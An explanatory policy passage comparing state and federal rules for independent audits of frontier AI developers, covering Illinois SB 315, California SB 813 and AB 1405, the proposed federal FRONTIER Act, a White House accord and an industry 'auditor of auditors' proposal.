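According to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three states with such laws that requires large frontier developers to get an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Neither side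 may have a financial interest in the other.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own safety framework. The audit would catch a developer that violated its framework, but the auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is adequate.

Illinois also leaves publication to the developer, which has 30 days to post a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state's emergency agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the law allows redactions in that version too. The law otherwise gives the auditor good access, but the redactions weaken it because a regulator may know that the auditor found something without learning what it was.

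California's SB 813 creates a list of designated independent verification organizations (IVOs) but does not require anyone to use them. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls it a voluntary, flexible framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028, after consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

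The main benefit of using an IVO may come in court. An early version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it. That is a better rule while nobody knows how good the audits will be, though it gives developers less reason to pay for one. In a similar pilot scheme in Connecticut, a state department may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

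From January 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to sell or carry out audits of whether an AI company's controls comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while taking part in its audit. The public can report misconduct, and an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes furthest. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO for as long as they met those thresholds. The IVO would judge whether the safety framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. It would have to disclose in its report any important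 limits the developer placed on its access.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would have the government write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. That would make it harder for developers to promise very little. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Honest verifiers could disagree widely about whether a model meets that standard, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a lenient one had acted in bad faith. The bill does require an annual federal report on how independent the IVOs are.

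The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The largest developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients. The state rules could end well before then, depending on how Congress handled the transition. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

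Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. No court can enforce the accord, so it relies on the companies to keep their word.

The pledges on embedded evaluators are voluntary too. Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them, which Charnock and colleagues describe as a commitment to a continuing arrangement. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. The AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions for such assessments, which outsiders could compare with the eventual contracts.

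Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for the whole industry, modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. It would write the standards, subject to final government approval, and could take away an auditor's accreditation. It could also compare several auditors' work on the same kind of model, and might notice if one of them never found anything wrong. However, if developers controlled its budget or its board, they would regain influence over the auditors through it.
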